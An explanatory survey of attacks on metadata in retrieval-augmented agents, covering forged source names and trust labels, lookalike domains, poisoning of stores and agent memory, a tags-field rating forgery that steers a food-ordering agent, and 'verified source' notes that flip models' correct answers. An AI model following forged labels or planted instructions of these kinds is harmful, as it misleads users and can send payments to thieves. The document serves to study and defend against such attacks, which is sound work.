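# Attacks on provenance and category metadata in retrieval-augmented agents

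## How retrieval-augmented agents use metadata, and who can write it

A retrieval-augmented agent is a software system in which a large language model looks up information before it answers a question or takes an action. It builds on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which supplies information missing from the model's training data, such as recent events and a company's private files. In plain RAG, the software searches a store of documents once and pastes the best matches into the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. An agent can also search again in different words, call tools that send emails or pay invoices, and keep notes for later sessions. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes a loop in which the agent forms beliefs from what it reads, turns them into a plan, and carries out the parts that the surrounding software permits.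 The result of each action then changes the agent's beliefs.

The items in the store carry metadata, such as their source, date, author, category or trust level. Some of it records provenance, meaning where an item came from and what happened to it on the way. These fields help decide which items a search returns, which of two conflicting items the agent accepts, and what the agent may do as a result. Anyone who can write or forge them can steer the agent without changing the model.

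A purchasing agent might read a firm's accounts mailbox, keep the supplier records and prepare payments. Suppose an email arrives in which a regular supplier gives a new bank account for future invoices. It may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, or it may come from a thief. The genuine and fraudulent versions can be identical except for the account number and their provenance. Human clerks have long faced the same trick. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put 2025 losses from business email compromise, the wider class of fraud, at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) describes how an Australian construction firm paid a AU$900,000 invoice sent from a supplier's genuine address, after criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details.

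### One email, from arrival to memory

In the first step, ingestion, software fetches the message and copies it into the agent's store. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, draw a trust boundary at this step because material that an outsider may control enters storage and stays there. The software can admit, quarantine or drop the message based on the sender's address, the arrival time and the channel.

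Next the software cuts the text into chunks, passages short enough to search and to fit into a prompt. Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cut 25 annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission into 4,490 chunks of about 350 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). Section headings can guide the cuts, but for security it matters more that each chunk inherits the metadata of its source document. If the chunk with the new account number does not inherit the sender and date of its parent email, every later step handles a sentence about a bank account with no record of who sent it or when.

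Yousuf and colleagues labelled each chunk with a flat list of fields that included company name, form type, section heading, filing date and industry code. Other systems add a trust label, which records how far an item may be relied on. The memory system that Karunanidhi describes in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) sets this label when an item is written, based on the channel it came through and not on whether it is true. The user's own messages count as internal or privileged, while tool output, web pages and writes from other agents count as untrusted. A program that writes to the memory can declare a lower trust level than its own but not a higher one. Under such a scheme, both supplier emails would get the same low label because they would come in through the same mail tool. To tell them apart, the purchasing agent would need a finer field, such as the authenticated sending domain.

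An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the agent searches, an encoder does the same to the question. The retriever scores each text *T* against the question *Q* by

*S*(*Q*, *T*) = cos( *f*(*Q*), *f*(*T*) ),

where *f* is the embedding model and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. (Some systems use the dot product instead, or separate encoders for questions and texts.) Metadata can enter this score. One method puts the fields in front of the chunk as ordinary text before embedding. Another embeds the fields separately and adds the two vectors, with a weight α on the text and 1 − α on the fields.

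Metadata can improve retrieval substantially. For one embedding model and the more general half of their questions, Yousuf and colleagues found that the first five results included a supporting chunk 33% of the time without metadata, 55% with the metadata fields placed in front of the chunk text, and 63% with added vectors at α = 0.5. The test was small, with 120 questions about four companies, and none of the metadata was falsified. Presumably, a header can also move a wrong chunk into the first five results.

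Filtering narrows the search before items are ranked. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) documents a deployment in which a filter limits each search to a relevant part of the knowledge base, such as the articles on one product category, without changing how items are scored. An item filed elsewhere cannot be retrieved, however well its text matches. Ranking then orders the remaining items, and top-k retrieval keeps the k highest, often five or ten. A ranker may add other terms to similarity, and Karunanidhi's adds one for trust. If the purchasing agent searches for the supplier's account number and both last year's contract and this morning's email match, a date or trust term may determine which ranks higher.

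The software then inserts the selected passages into the prompt, sometimes with their source names and dates. Nouyep and colleagues place their other trust boundary here, because anything an attacker has put into a retrieved passage can now influence the output directly. The model receives labels, passages and instructions as a single sequence of tokens, and how much the labels affect its output is an empirical question.

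Then the agent answers or acts. Software around the model can read the metadata again for enforcement, which means applying a rule whatever the model decides. For example, it can hold any payment to an account whose details came only from an unconfirmed email.

Finally, the agent may store what it has learned. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four routes into long-term memory. An agent writes because a text told it to, because its standing instructions tell it to save relevant facts, because it is condensing a long history, or because it is turning a finished task into a reusable procedure. The researchers found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where stored entries came from, and agents later retrieve those entries without checking. An agent could therefore keep a note of the supplier's "current" account number with no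 record of the email it came from. In tests on two agent systems, memory attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average.

### Who writes the fields

| Field | Who writes it | What reads it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The item's author, or the ingestion software from the channel | Ranker, model, payment rules | Which of two conflicting items the agent accepts |
| Date | The author, or the receiving server on arrival | Filter, ranker, model | Whether an item counts as current |
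| Trust level | Usually the ingestion software | Ranker, enforcement rules | How high an item ranks and which actions it can support |
| Category | The author, an administrator or an automatic classifier | Filter | Whether a search covers the item at all |
| Signature | The holder of a cryptographic key | Verification software | Whether the content still matches what the key holder signed |

Three of the five rows name the author as a possible writer, and for the purchasing agent the author may be the thief. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that a retrieval library such as FAISS, which is widely used for vector search, does not track who owns a document or who may write one. The system around it has to track both.

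An in-band label is part of the item's own text, such as a line in an email naming the finance director as its source, or a "last reviewed" date at the top of a web page. The item's author can write it, so for security purposes it is no different from the rest of the content. An out-of-band label is stored apart from the text, in a record that the system keeps and the author cannot write to.

Email engineers dealt with this difference long before language-model agents existed. A receiving mail server can check whether a message comes from the domain it names and record the result in a header called Authentication-Results. But a sender can add the same header in advance, because a header is only text at the top of a message. Kucherawy (2019), in *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status*, the internet standard for this header, therefore warns that its presence does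 not make its contents valid. The receiving organisation has to delete incoming copies that bear its own name, so that any copy bearing that name later must have been added inside its boundary. Mail software also typically ignores the header inside a forwarded attachment, because that message has left the boundary and come back.

The same confusion can arise later in the pipeline. A system may store the source correctly in a database field but then print it as a line of text at the top of each chunk. If the email's author has put a similar line in the body, the prompt contains two competing labels, and the model has no reliable way to distinguish the system's label from the author's.

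### Four abilities of an attacker

How much an attacker can do to metadata depends on what the attacker can write. Four abilities, in rising order, cover the cases.

The least capable attacker can only write content. They get a text into a place the agent reads, by editing a wiki page, publishing a website or sending an email, and control only its wording. This lets them forge any in-band label but no out-of-band ones. Much of the research starts with this kind of attacker. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 of which cover attacks on the knowledge store before retrieval. Of the 56 defence papers, only 4 deal mainly with the matching layer, where provenance controls belong.

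Some attackers can also write the item's own fields. A merchant fills in the tags on a product listing, and an email's sender chooses the display name and subject line. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes a food-delivery case in which a user wants noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The platform's rating field lists one restaurant at 4.5 and the attacker's at 3.9. The attacker writes a claim of a 4.9 platform rating in the tags field, which merchants control, and the agent orders from the attacker. Merchants are allowed to write tags but not to set platform ratings, yet the tool gives the agent both fields without marking who wrote each one.

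An attacker who impersonates a source goes further, sending the item with the credentials of somebody the system trusts, as happened to the Australian construction firm. The mail server would correctly record the supplier's domain, because the message did come from the supplier's system, even though the supplier didn't send it. Even a carefully kept out-of-band label gives no protection against this, because the system itself writes the misleading value.

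The most powerful attackers have access to the database or the agent's memory, so they can raise a trust label, move an item to another category or change the supplier's account number without sending an email. Researchers often assume that attackers cannot do this. In Dash and colleagues' study, the attacker can neither edit the memory nor pose as the user, and in Karunanidhi's, the attacker cannot raise the trust level of what they write. Results obtained under these limits show how much a correct label helps, but not how hard it is to keep the label correct.

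### Metadata attacks, planted instructions and false content

Prompt injection, poisoning with false content and metadata attacks often reach an agent through the same channel and are easy to confuse. In prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in material the agent will read, hoping the model will obey it as if it came from the user. In the noodle case, an injected instruction to ignore the other restaurants would sit in the same tags field as the false rating. Kariyappa and colleagues show that a guardrail on the agent's actions blocks the purchase that follows from the instruction but approves the one that follows from the rating, because that purchase looks sensible given the evidence. The false rating was a metadata attack because it changed what the agent took to be the platform's own data. A metadata attack can also leave the main content unchanged. In *Hidden in the Metadata*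 (2026), false captions on unaltered images were enough to change both what a system retrieved and what it answered.

An attacker can also poison a store with false content alone, without including instructions or forging a metadata field. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced this attack and set two conditions for a planted text. Under the retrieval condition, the text's vector must be close enough to the target question's to put the text in the top k. Under the generation condition, a model that reads the text must give the attacker's answer. The conditions can conflict, since a text identical to the question would be retrieved but might not give the model any new information. The attack therefore joins two pieces of text, one written for the retriever and one for the model. With five such texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 clean ones, the attack success rate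 (the share of attempts in which the system gives the attacker's answer) reached 97% on one standard set of questions.

Later work qualifies that number. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, notes that the five planted texts could fill all five retrieved places, leaving the model little or nothing true to weigh against them. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the version of the attack that needs no access to the retriever. Its success rate was 62% on the same question set and fell to 11% when they added more correct texts to the store. Korn allowed one planted text among ten retrieved and used a stronger attack, whose text dismisses the correct answer as outdated and presents the false one as confirmed by the latest data. It succeeded on 81.9% of the questions that plain RAG otherwise answered correctly, and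 on 43.8% for an agent that could search repeatedly. A plain false statement succeeded on 49.3% and 14.9%, counting only cases where the system retrieved it. Much of the stronger attack's advantage thus came from wording about which sources are current. Such wording is effectively an in-band label, which blurs the boundary between false content and false metadata.

Screening does little against false content. Karunanidhi planted false statements in an agent's memory, with no instructions and no tuning against the retriever, until they made up 1.2% of it. Accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A four-stage filter that caught 83% of injected instructions in separate tests blocked none of the 360 false memories. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of the same kind would do no better, because nothing in the text shows that a statement is false, so the filter would need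 to have the right answer already. To protect the purchasing agent, it would need the supplier's real account number, which the agent was reading the email to find.

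## Source names: how the stated origin changes what an agent selects

An agent that cannot judge a statement from its text alone has good reason to consider its source. A source tag, meaning a field or phrase that names an item's origin, can convey three things: whether the named party really sent or published the item (identity), how good that party's items usually are (reputation), and how reliable this particular item is. An item can easily meet some of these standards and not others. In the Australian invoice fraud, the address was genuine and the supplier was established, but the account number was false.

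Experiments suggest that language models respond mostly to the reputation of the named source, even when that source had nothing to do with the item. Researchers call this a source preference, meaning a measured tendency to select items that carry certain names. The term does not imply that the models have wishes or beliefs.

### Identical content under different names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models from six developers on news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and online shops. In their direct tests, they gave a model two names and asked it to rank them, for example on journalistic standards. In their indirect tests, they gave it two items with the same meaning, put a different name on each, and asked it to choose an article to publish, a paper for a seminar or a product to buy. They controlled for order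 and compared every pair of sources equally often, so a simple percentage describes the result for a source *s*:

*P*(*s*) = (comparisons in which the model chose *s*) / (all comparisons that included *s*).

A model that ignored names would choose each source about 50% of the time, and some small models came close to this. In the indirect shop test, the percentages for Llama-3.2-1B had a standard deviation of zero, compared with 20 percentage points for the larger Phi-4. Where models had strong preferences, they mostly ranked the sources similarly, even when the models came from different developers.

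Direct and indirect tests often gave different results. Ministral-8B's percentages for shops had a standard deviation of 28.8 points when it ranked names and 0.4 when it chose between products. A model's preference can even reverse. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports 195 such checks on 13 open models, and in 38 of them a model favoured one kind of source when asked but the opposite kind when it had to settle a factual conflict. Developers who want to know how an agent will treat a source therefore have to observe the choices it makes.

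The preferences also depend on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) won 96% of its comparisons for papers about health and 19% for papers about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. So the models seem to have absorbed sources' reputations for expertise in particular fields, and do not simply pick the most famous name. There were exceptions, such as the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* ranking above a specialist translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

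A source name can affect a model's answer even when the name is new to the model. Schuster and colleagues gave each model two tables that disagreed about one fact, then measured how the probability of each answer changed when the tables were labelled with invented sources. Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. A model may also infer what an unfamiliar website is from the words in its address. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3 mistook migrationcenter.co.uk for an immigration and visa service and so misjudged its credibility.

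Khan and colleagues found that source names affect selection even among real articles, which differ in substance and style. They took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that sets left, centre and right-leaning coverage side by side, and had models pick one of three articles on each event. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices substantially. Swapping the names between articles also had a substantial effect, and models chose right-leaning articles more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. The smaller models again showed weaker effects.

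### Preferences in live search

In ordinary use, an agent writes its own queries, and each site offers different items. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for academic papers. The agents searched the live web, saw up to ten results at a time, and chose from titles, short extracts and web addresses without opening any page. The researchers treated the registered domain, such as booking.com, as the source.

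An agent may often select a site's results because they are better or because they appear higher on the list. To rule out these explanations, Song and colleagues removed addresses and source names, then had a separate model judge which of the user's requirements each result met. The model agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The researchers paired results from different sites that appeared on the same list and met exactly the same requirements. They then reran each list in every rotation, so that each result appeared once in each position, and compared the two results in each pair position by position.

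A comparison scores 1 if the agent selected only the first item, −1 if it selected only the second, and 0 otherwise. A plain average of these scores would flatter a site that mostly faced weak rivals. The researchers therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating competitors from paired contests, which gives each site a rating β, with the average site at 0. The preference score τ is the expected result against that average site:

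τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν exp(β/2)),

where ν captures how often comparisons end in a tie. A τ of 0.10 means that the agent selects the site's items 10 percentage points more often than an average site's items that meet the same requirements.

Every agent favoured some sites and avoided others in all three domains, and the agents largely agreed on which. All twelve favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences, so the effect does not seem to be fading as models improve, although neither Song and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested the strongest commercial models.

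Song and colleagues also paired items so that one met exactly one requirement fewer than the other, and considered only cases where the agent selected one of the two. When the less suitable item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent chose the less suitable item a median of 68% of the time across agents and domains. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

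Not all of that gap should be attributed to the name. The avoided sites included Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, and a post about a hotel may be less useful than a booking page even if both extracts mention the same pool and breakfast. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of product recommendations, found near-total brand dominance between otherwise identical products, but this disappeared once the products differed in quality. Its result may differ from Song's because stated product specifications are easy to compare, whereas Song's agents had to work out from a few lines of text which requirements an item met.

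### Why relabelling isolates the name

Two further experiments by Song and colleagues separate the effect of a source's name from the effect of everything that normally comes with it. In one, they replayed the same result lists, first with the addresses removed and the source names masked in the text, then with both restored. Restoring them raised the average score of favoured sites by 5.8 percentage points and lowered that of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the eleven agents tested, more than 80% of the change came from the address alone.

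The other experiment used matched pairs, each with one item from a favoured site and one from an avoided site. The researchers masked source names in the text and showed each pair four times, with the true addresses in both orders and with the addresses swapped in both orders. An agent that always picks the item with the better description would pick the favoured address in two of the four showings, and so would an agent that always picks whichever item comes first. Apart from chance, only a response to the address itself can move the result away from 50%. Because the researchers set the address themselves and held the rest fixed, any difference beyond chance is a causal effect of the name. Ordinary search records can show only a correlation, because Walmart's address always appears with Walmart's listings.

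Every agent chose the option with the favoured address more than half the time in every domain. In shopping, the gap between the two addresses ranged from 19 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano to 65 for Llama-4-Maverick, which chose the product with the favoured address 82% of the time. The gaps were smaller for academic papers (9 to 21 points) and accommodation (2.5 to 24 points). Three of the twelve accommodation gaps were not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) reports a similar test of trust labels, in which swapping "high" and "low" without changing any text or source name changed a fact-checking agent's verdict on some claims.

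### Impersonating a brand or a handle

The relabelling experiment amounts to a successful impersonation under laboratory conditions. In half of the showings, a real item carried a false address and gained the advantage associated with that address. False outlet names had the same effect in Khan and colleagues' indirect news test, where a language model had written all the articles.

An agent's preference for a source can depend on which form of the source's name it sees. When Khan and colleagues labelled articles "Associated Press Fact Check", GPT-4.1-Nano chose them 80% of the time. This fell to 53% with the organisation's X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% with the address of its X account, but its ordinary web address caused no such drop. Khan and colleagues interpret this result as a failure to connect the handle with the organisation, though a model might also reasonably treat social media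 posts as less careful than published articles. The genuine handle gave articles almost no advantage, while anyone who typed the full name into a source field would presumably have gained the full advantage, because the model responded to the familiar name without checking who had supplied it.

An in-band name is trivial to fake. An address recorded by the search software is harder to fake because the attacker needs a page at that address, and the hiding experiment suggests that addresses account for most of the effect. Attackers usually use a lookalike address instead. *ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) distinguishes typosquatting, which misspells a brand's domain, from combosquatting, which adds a word to it, as in example-login. Adding a word such as "official" can shift a model's judgement of the domain in either direction. An attacker can also put the brand at the front of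 an address, because the owner of a domain can create any subdomain under it without further registration (*Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025). *MalURLBench* (2026) collects 61,845 disguised addresses for testing whether web agents accept them.

None of these studies measured how much of a brand's selection advantage a lookalike inherits. Mashood and Nabeel (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, which tested four models on domains linked to 36 brands that phishers often imitate. In 89% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could name from memory the brand that a domain evoked, and it did about equally well whether or not the brand owned the domain. When asked whether the brand owned the domain, no model scored above 0.37 on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. The models erred on the side of caution, nearly always answering no when unsure.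 But an agent choosing between two search results is not normally asked who owns a domain, so a lookalike may still benefit from the reputation of the brand it evokes.

Access to WHOIS, the public lookup service for domain registrations, helped a great deal, and the best model scored 0.86 with it. That score probably overstates how well the method works, because Mashood and Nabeel had already used WHOIS records to decide which domains the brands owned.

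An attacker can avoid forgery by publishing on a site that agents already favour. When searching for academic papers, Song's agents favoured the preprint server arXiv and, in most cases, GitHub Pages, a hosting service where almost anyone can put up a website. The address is then correct, but it identifies the host rather than the author.

### Is it rational to prefer reputable sources?

A person choosing a hotel from two short extracts would also consider which site each came from, and there is evidence that the agents tend to prefer sites whose items meet more of the requirements. For the 20 sites that appeared most often for each agent, Song and colleagues found that the preference score correlated with the average share of requirements a site's items met, at 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for papers. The NEJM result can be defended in the same way, since a medical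 journal is a poor guide to work on computer vision.

Source names also seem to matter less when the model can judge the content for itself, perhaps because it uses reputation to fill gaps in the evidence. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) changed only the line that attributed a proposed answer to the model itself or to another source. Ratings of the answer's reliability moved by about 0.1 on a seven-point scale, and the models corrected every wrong answer under both attributions.

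Song and colleagues tested one such gap, missing prices. When a user had set a price limit and neither listing gave a price, some agents justified choosing the favoured shop by saying it was usually cheap. After the researchers added the same acceptable price to both listings, the favoured shop's share fell for all five agents tested, from 88% to 59% for Tulu-3-8B but only from 96% to 94% for Qwen3.5-27B. Missing prices therefore explain part of the preference, though very little of it for some agents. Other unstated details, such as delivery or returns, may explain some of the rest.

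Training can teach a model to favour a source name even when the name no longer indicates a better option. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three models to choose the better of two products. In one version, the better product carried a particular shop's name 80% of the time. After training, the models chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where both products met the user's requirements equally well, up from about 50% before. The training had rewarded only the choice of better products, but the models had learned to use the name as a shortcut for finding them. Some other source preferences are harder to justify. Khan and colleagues found that models often judged a news outlet's prestige differently depending on whether it was described as "established in" a given year or as so many years old, although both phrases give the same information.

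The larger weakness in the defence appears once somebody is trying to deceive the agent. Let *g* be the probability that an item really comes from the party named on it, *q* the share of that party's items that are sound, and *r* the share of an impostor's items that are sound. The chance that this item is sound is then

*g q* + (1 − *g*) *r*.

Reputation is evidence only about *q*, the chance that a source's genuine messages are correct. Suppose that 95% of a supplier's genuine messages about payment are correct, that no impostor's are, and that half the emails announcing new bank details in the supplier's name are forged. The chance that the purchasing agent has a correct account number is then 47.5%, even if the supplier has been reliable for ten years. The names with the highest *q* are also the most worth forging, so an agent that relies more on reputation gives attackers more reason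 to forge messages, which lowers *g*, the chance that a message is genuine. Preferring reputable sources can be reasonable for a shopper comparing genuine listings, but an agent that pays invoices needs to check the sender's identity separately first.

### Can a prompt switch the preference off?

The findings of the two main studies conflict less than they seem to on whether a prompt can reduce source preference. Khan and colleagues told models to set aside preconceived notions about news sources and judge only the quality of the article. The instruction did little, and sometimes it increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist material. Song and colleagues report that a prompt can reduce source preference, but only one of the two they tried worked. The first told the agent that a shop's address had no relation to the product's price, and the second told it that the avoided shop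 was usually cheap. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the favoured shop's product and the effect of adding the same price to both listings.

| Agent | No intervention | Same price added | Told the address is irrelevant to price | Told the avoided shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7 | 88.6 | 96.7 | 83.2 |
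| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 66.2 | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 73.9 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6 | 59.3 | 87.5 | 75.8 |

The findings are compatible because telling a model to disregard a name has almost no effect, while giving it a competing reason changes its choices. Khan and colleagues also saw the second effect in a test with Amazon sellers, where an instruction to focus on price raised the rate at which GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%.

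Adding a competing reason to the prompt has drawbacks as a defence. The developer must know in advance which shop the agent avoids, and must make a claim about that shop's prices that may be untrue. Even with this reason in the prompt, four of the five agents chose the favoured shop's product more than 70% of the time. An attacker could also impersonate the shop that the prompt recommends.

Changing the training data worked better on genuine brands. Before the extra training, three models chose Amazon over other shops in 54% to 63% of comparisons between equally suitable products. After training in which Amazon's name accompanied the better product exactly half the time, they did so in 50% to 52%. This training would have to be repeated for every name that matters, and it doesn't verify who sent an item. A simpler measure is to hide source names from the model while it compares items, as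 Song and colleagues did in their replayed searches, and have other software check the origin of whatever it selects. But the model then also loses useful information about a source's reputation, which matters most when the extracts it sees leave out what the user asked for.

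## Claims of authority: "verified" notes, forged institutions and invented agreement

A claim of authority is text that presents an item as deserving belief, such as the line "verified by our accounts department" in an email about a supplier's new bank account. It differs from a source's name, which only identifies the supposed sender and leaves the agent to recall how reliable that sender usually is. It also differs from proof of origin, which is a check that an impostor would fail, such as a mail server's authentication result or a cryptographic signature. A claim of authority involves no check, so whoever writes the item can also write the claim, whether it is the word "verified", a professor's title, a journal reference or a set of approving reviews.

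Such a claim is still evidence if honest authors make it more often than dishonest ones. By Bayes' rule, an agent that sees the claim should multiply the odds that the item is sound by

*L* = *P*(claim | sound item) / *P*(claim | unsound item).

Suppose that one in ten genuine emails about new bank details contains the word "verified", and that six in ten fraudulent ones do, because thieves have more need of it. *L* is then 1/6, and the word lowers an email's chance of being genuine from one in two to one in seven. An agent that becomes more confident in the email after reading the word has therefore made a mistake. In psychology, authority bias is the tendency to believe a statement more because of the authority attached to it, whatever its content.

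### A "verified" note against a known answer

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, measured how often a note of this kind overturns a model's correct answer. They asked eight models trivia questions in three versions: without a note, with a one-sentence note in which an unnamed "verified source" endorsed the correct answer, and with the same note endorsing a wrong answer. The models answered in their own words. The flip rate is how often a model switched to the endorsed wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without a note.

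Seven of the eight models had flip rates between 45% and 88%. Grok-4.20 was highest at 87.5%, two OLMo models were at about 83%, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 were the lowest of the seven at about 45%. Gemini-3.1-Pro had a flip rate of only 0.6%, although the scoring software could read a final answer in only about 77% of its responses. The note was a bare assertion that gave no reasons and named nobody.

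Kumar and Chopra varied how strongly the note vouched for a wrong answer. In all five open models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified" version changed the most, though the two intermediate wordings did not always rank in order of strength. The question and the wrong answer were the same in every version, so the wrong answer's presence alone cannot explain the difference. Milder labels also have effects. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) reports that older models more often credited their answers to documents labelled as human-written, even when a model had written those documents.

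### Deference to sources and agreement with users

Developers already train models against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. That training might also reduce deference to sources if the two shared an internal mechanism. Kumar and Chopra therefore repeated the test with a user who claimed to be an expert and offered the same wrong answers. For GPT-5.4, the source note raised the rate of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3.1. For Grok-4.20, the source note raised the rate by 79.6 points and the user's claim raised it by 0.8. The gap was smaller in other models. In Qwen3.5, the user's claim had 85% of the effect of the source note.

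To look inside the open models, the researchers used activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They averaged the activations for prompts with a wrong source note and subtracted the average for the same questions without one. The result, scaled to length 1, is a "source direction" *v*. They built a "user direction" the same way. They could then remove a direction from an activation *h* while the model was running:

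*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*.

If both kinds of agreement depended on one mechanism, removing either direction should reduce both about equally. The table gives the change in how often each model accepted the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
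| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The separation is clear in GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5. In OLMo-3.1 it is only one-way, because removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. Results for a fourth model, OLMo-2, were inconclusive, because removing a direction for its general assistant persona affected source deference as much as removing the source direction did.

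The two directions are also nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that a large shared part represents that somebody has endorsed an answer and a small remainder represents who, but they did not isolate the shared part. They found support for the role of the remainder in a second test, where shifting activations along the contrast between source and user, with the text unchanged, removed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two kinds of agreement. The mechanisms therefore seem to overlap but differ, and a model that passes a sycophancy test may still fail when the false claim comes from a source.

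Removing a direction also reduced wrong answers by about 20 to 31 points when the note was in a system message or in a block formatted as a retrieved document. However, the benefit varied by model. Removing a related "authority direction" cut Qwen3.5's acceptance of wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%, but GPT-OSS's only from 59.9% to 44.0%, and Gemma-4's hardly at all. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the treated models still used correct sources, which is the purpose of retrieval.

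An earlier study seems to find the opposite. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That’s a Problem!*, use "authority bias" to mean a preference for the user over the database. They took passages that answered a question, replaced the answer with another of the same type, and had a model reword the result. They put one version in the user's message and the other in the retrieved text. The false version misled all six models more often when it came from the user, in extreme cases about three times as often.

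The studies are hard to compare directly. Li and colleagues set two full passages against each other, neither with a claim of verification. Kumar and Chopra set a single sentence against the model's own knowledge. Kumar and Chopra's models were also newer and may have had more training against agreeing with users. Neither result establishes a fixed ranking of users and sources.

Li and colleagues also found that the models fail at judging which passage is credible. When told where each passage came from and asked which was more credible, five models picked the true one 49% to 59% of the time, which is close to chance. Given only the true passage, they answered correctly 88% to 94% of the time. Error rates were particularly high for numerical answers because little in the surrounding text shows that a number is wrong, and account numbers are an extreme case.

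### Citations, and why prestige hardly counted

Citing a published work is a more elaborate claim of authority. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) built a benchmark, AuthorityBench, from 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They paired both true and false claims with both real and invented citations, giving four conditions of about 55,000 prompts each and 220,564 in total. They tested three models on the full set and four on a balanced sample of 15,000. Another model, given the correct answers, judged whether each response contained a hallucination, meaning plausible but false content.

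Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised the hallucination rate in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points over true claims with no citation. Real citations also raised it in six of the seven, by up to 16 points. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 24% of true claims with an invented citation and 42% of false claims with no citation, which contradicts Khurana and colleagues' description of the former as the worst condition for every model.

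In the models with the largest of these effects, invented citations seem to have increased suspicion of all claims rather than deference. A model that believed any claim with a citation would do better on true claims and worse on false ones. Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the three largest increases in hallucinations on true claims, but invented citations reduced their hallucinations on false claims by 7 to 14 points. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini did somewhat worse on false claims as well as true ones, by up to 5 points on the false claims, which is closer to what authority bias predicts.

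Two features of the benchmark also make the rates harder to interpret. The judge gave a single yes or no, so the totals do not separate denying a fact from other errors, such as vouching for the invented reference. The "real" citations for general knowledge came from other fields, because the Wikipedia-based claims had no academic references. Hallucination rates were highest for general knowledge, reaching 78% for Llama when an invented citation accompanied a true claim.

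Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 journals and other venues into four tiers of prestige and found that hallucination rates varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points across the tiers, with no steady rise or fall in any model. The rates varied more with the format of the citation, by 4 to 17 points. Opening with "According to", as Kumar and Chopra's notes did, was one of the two riskiest formats in five of the seven models.

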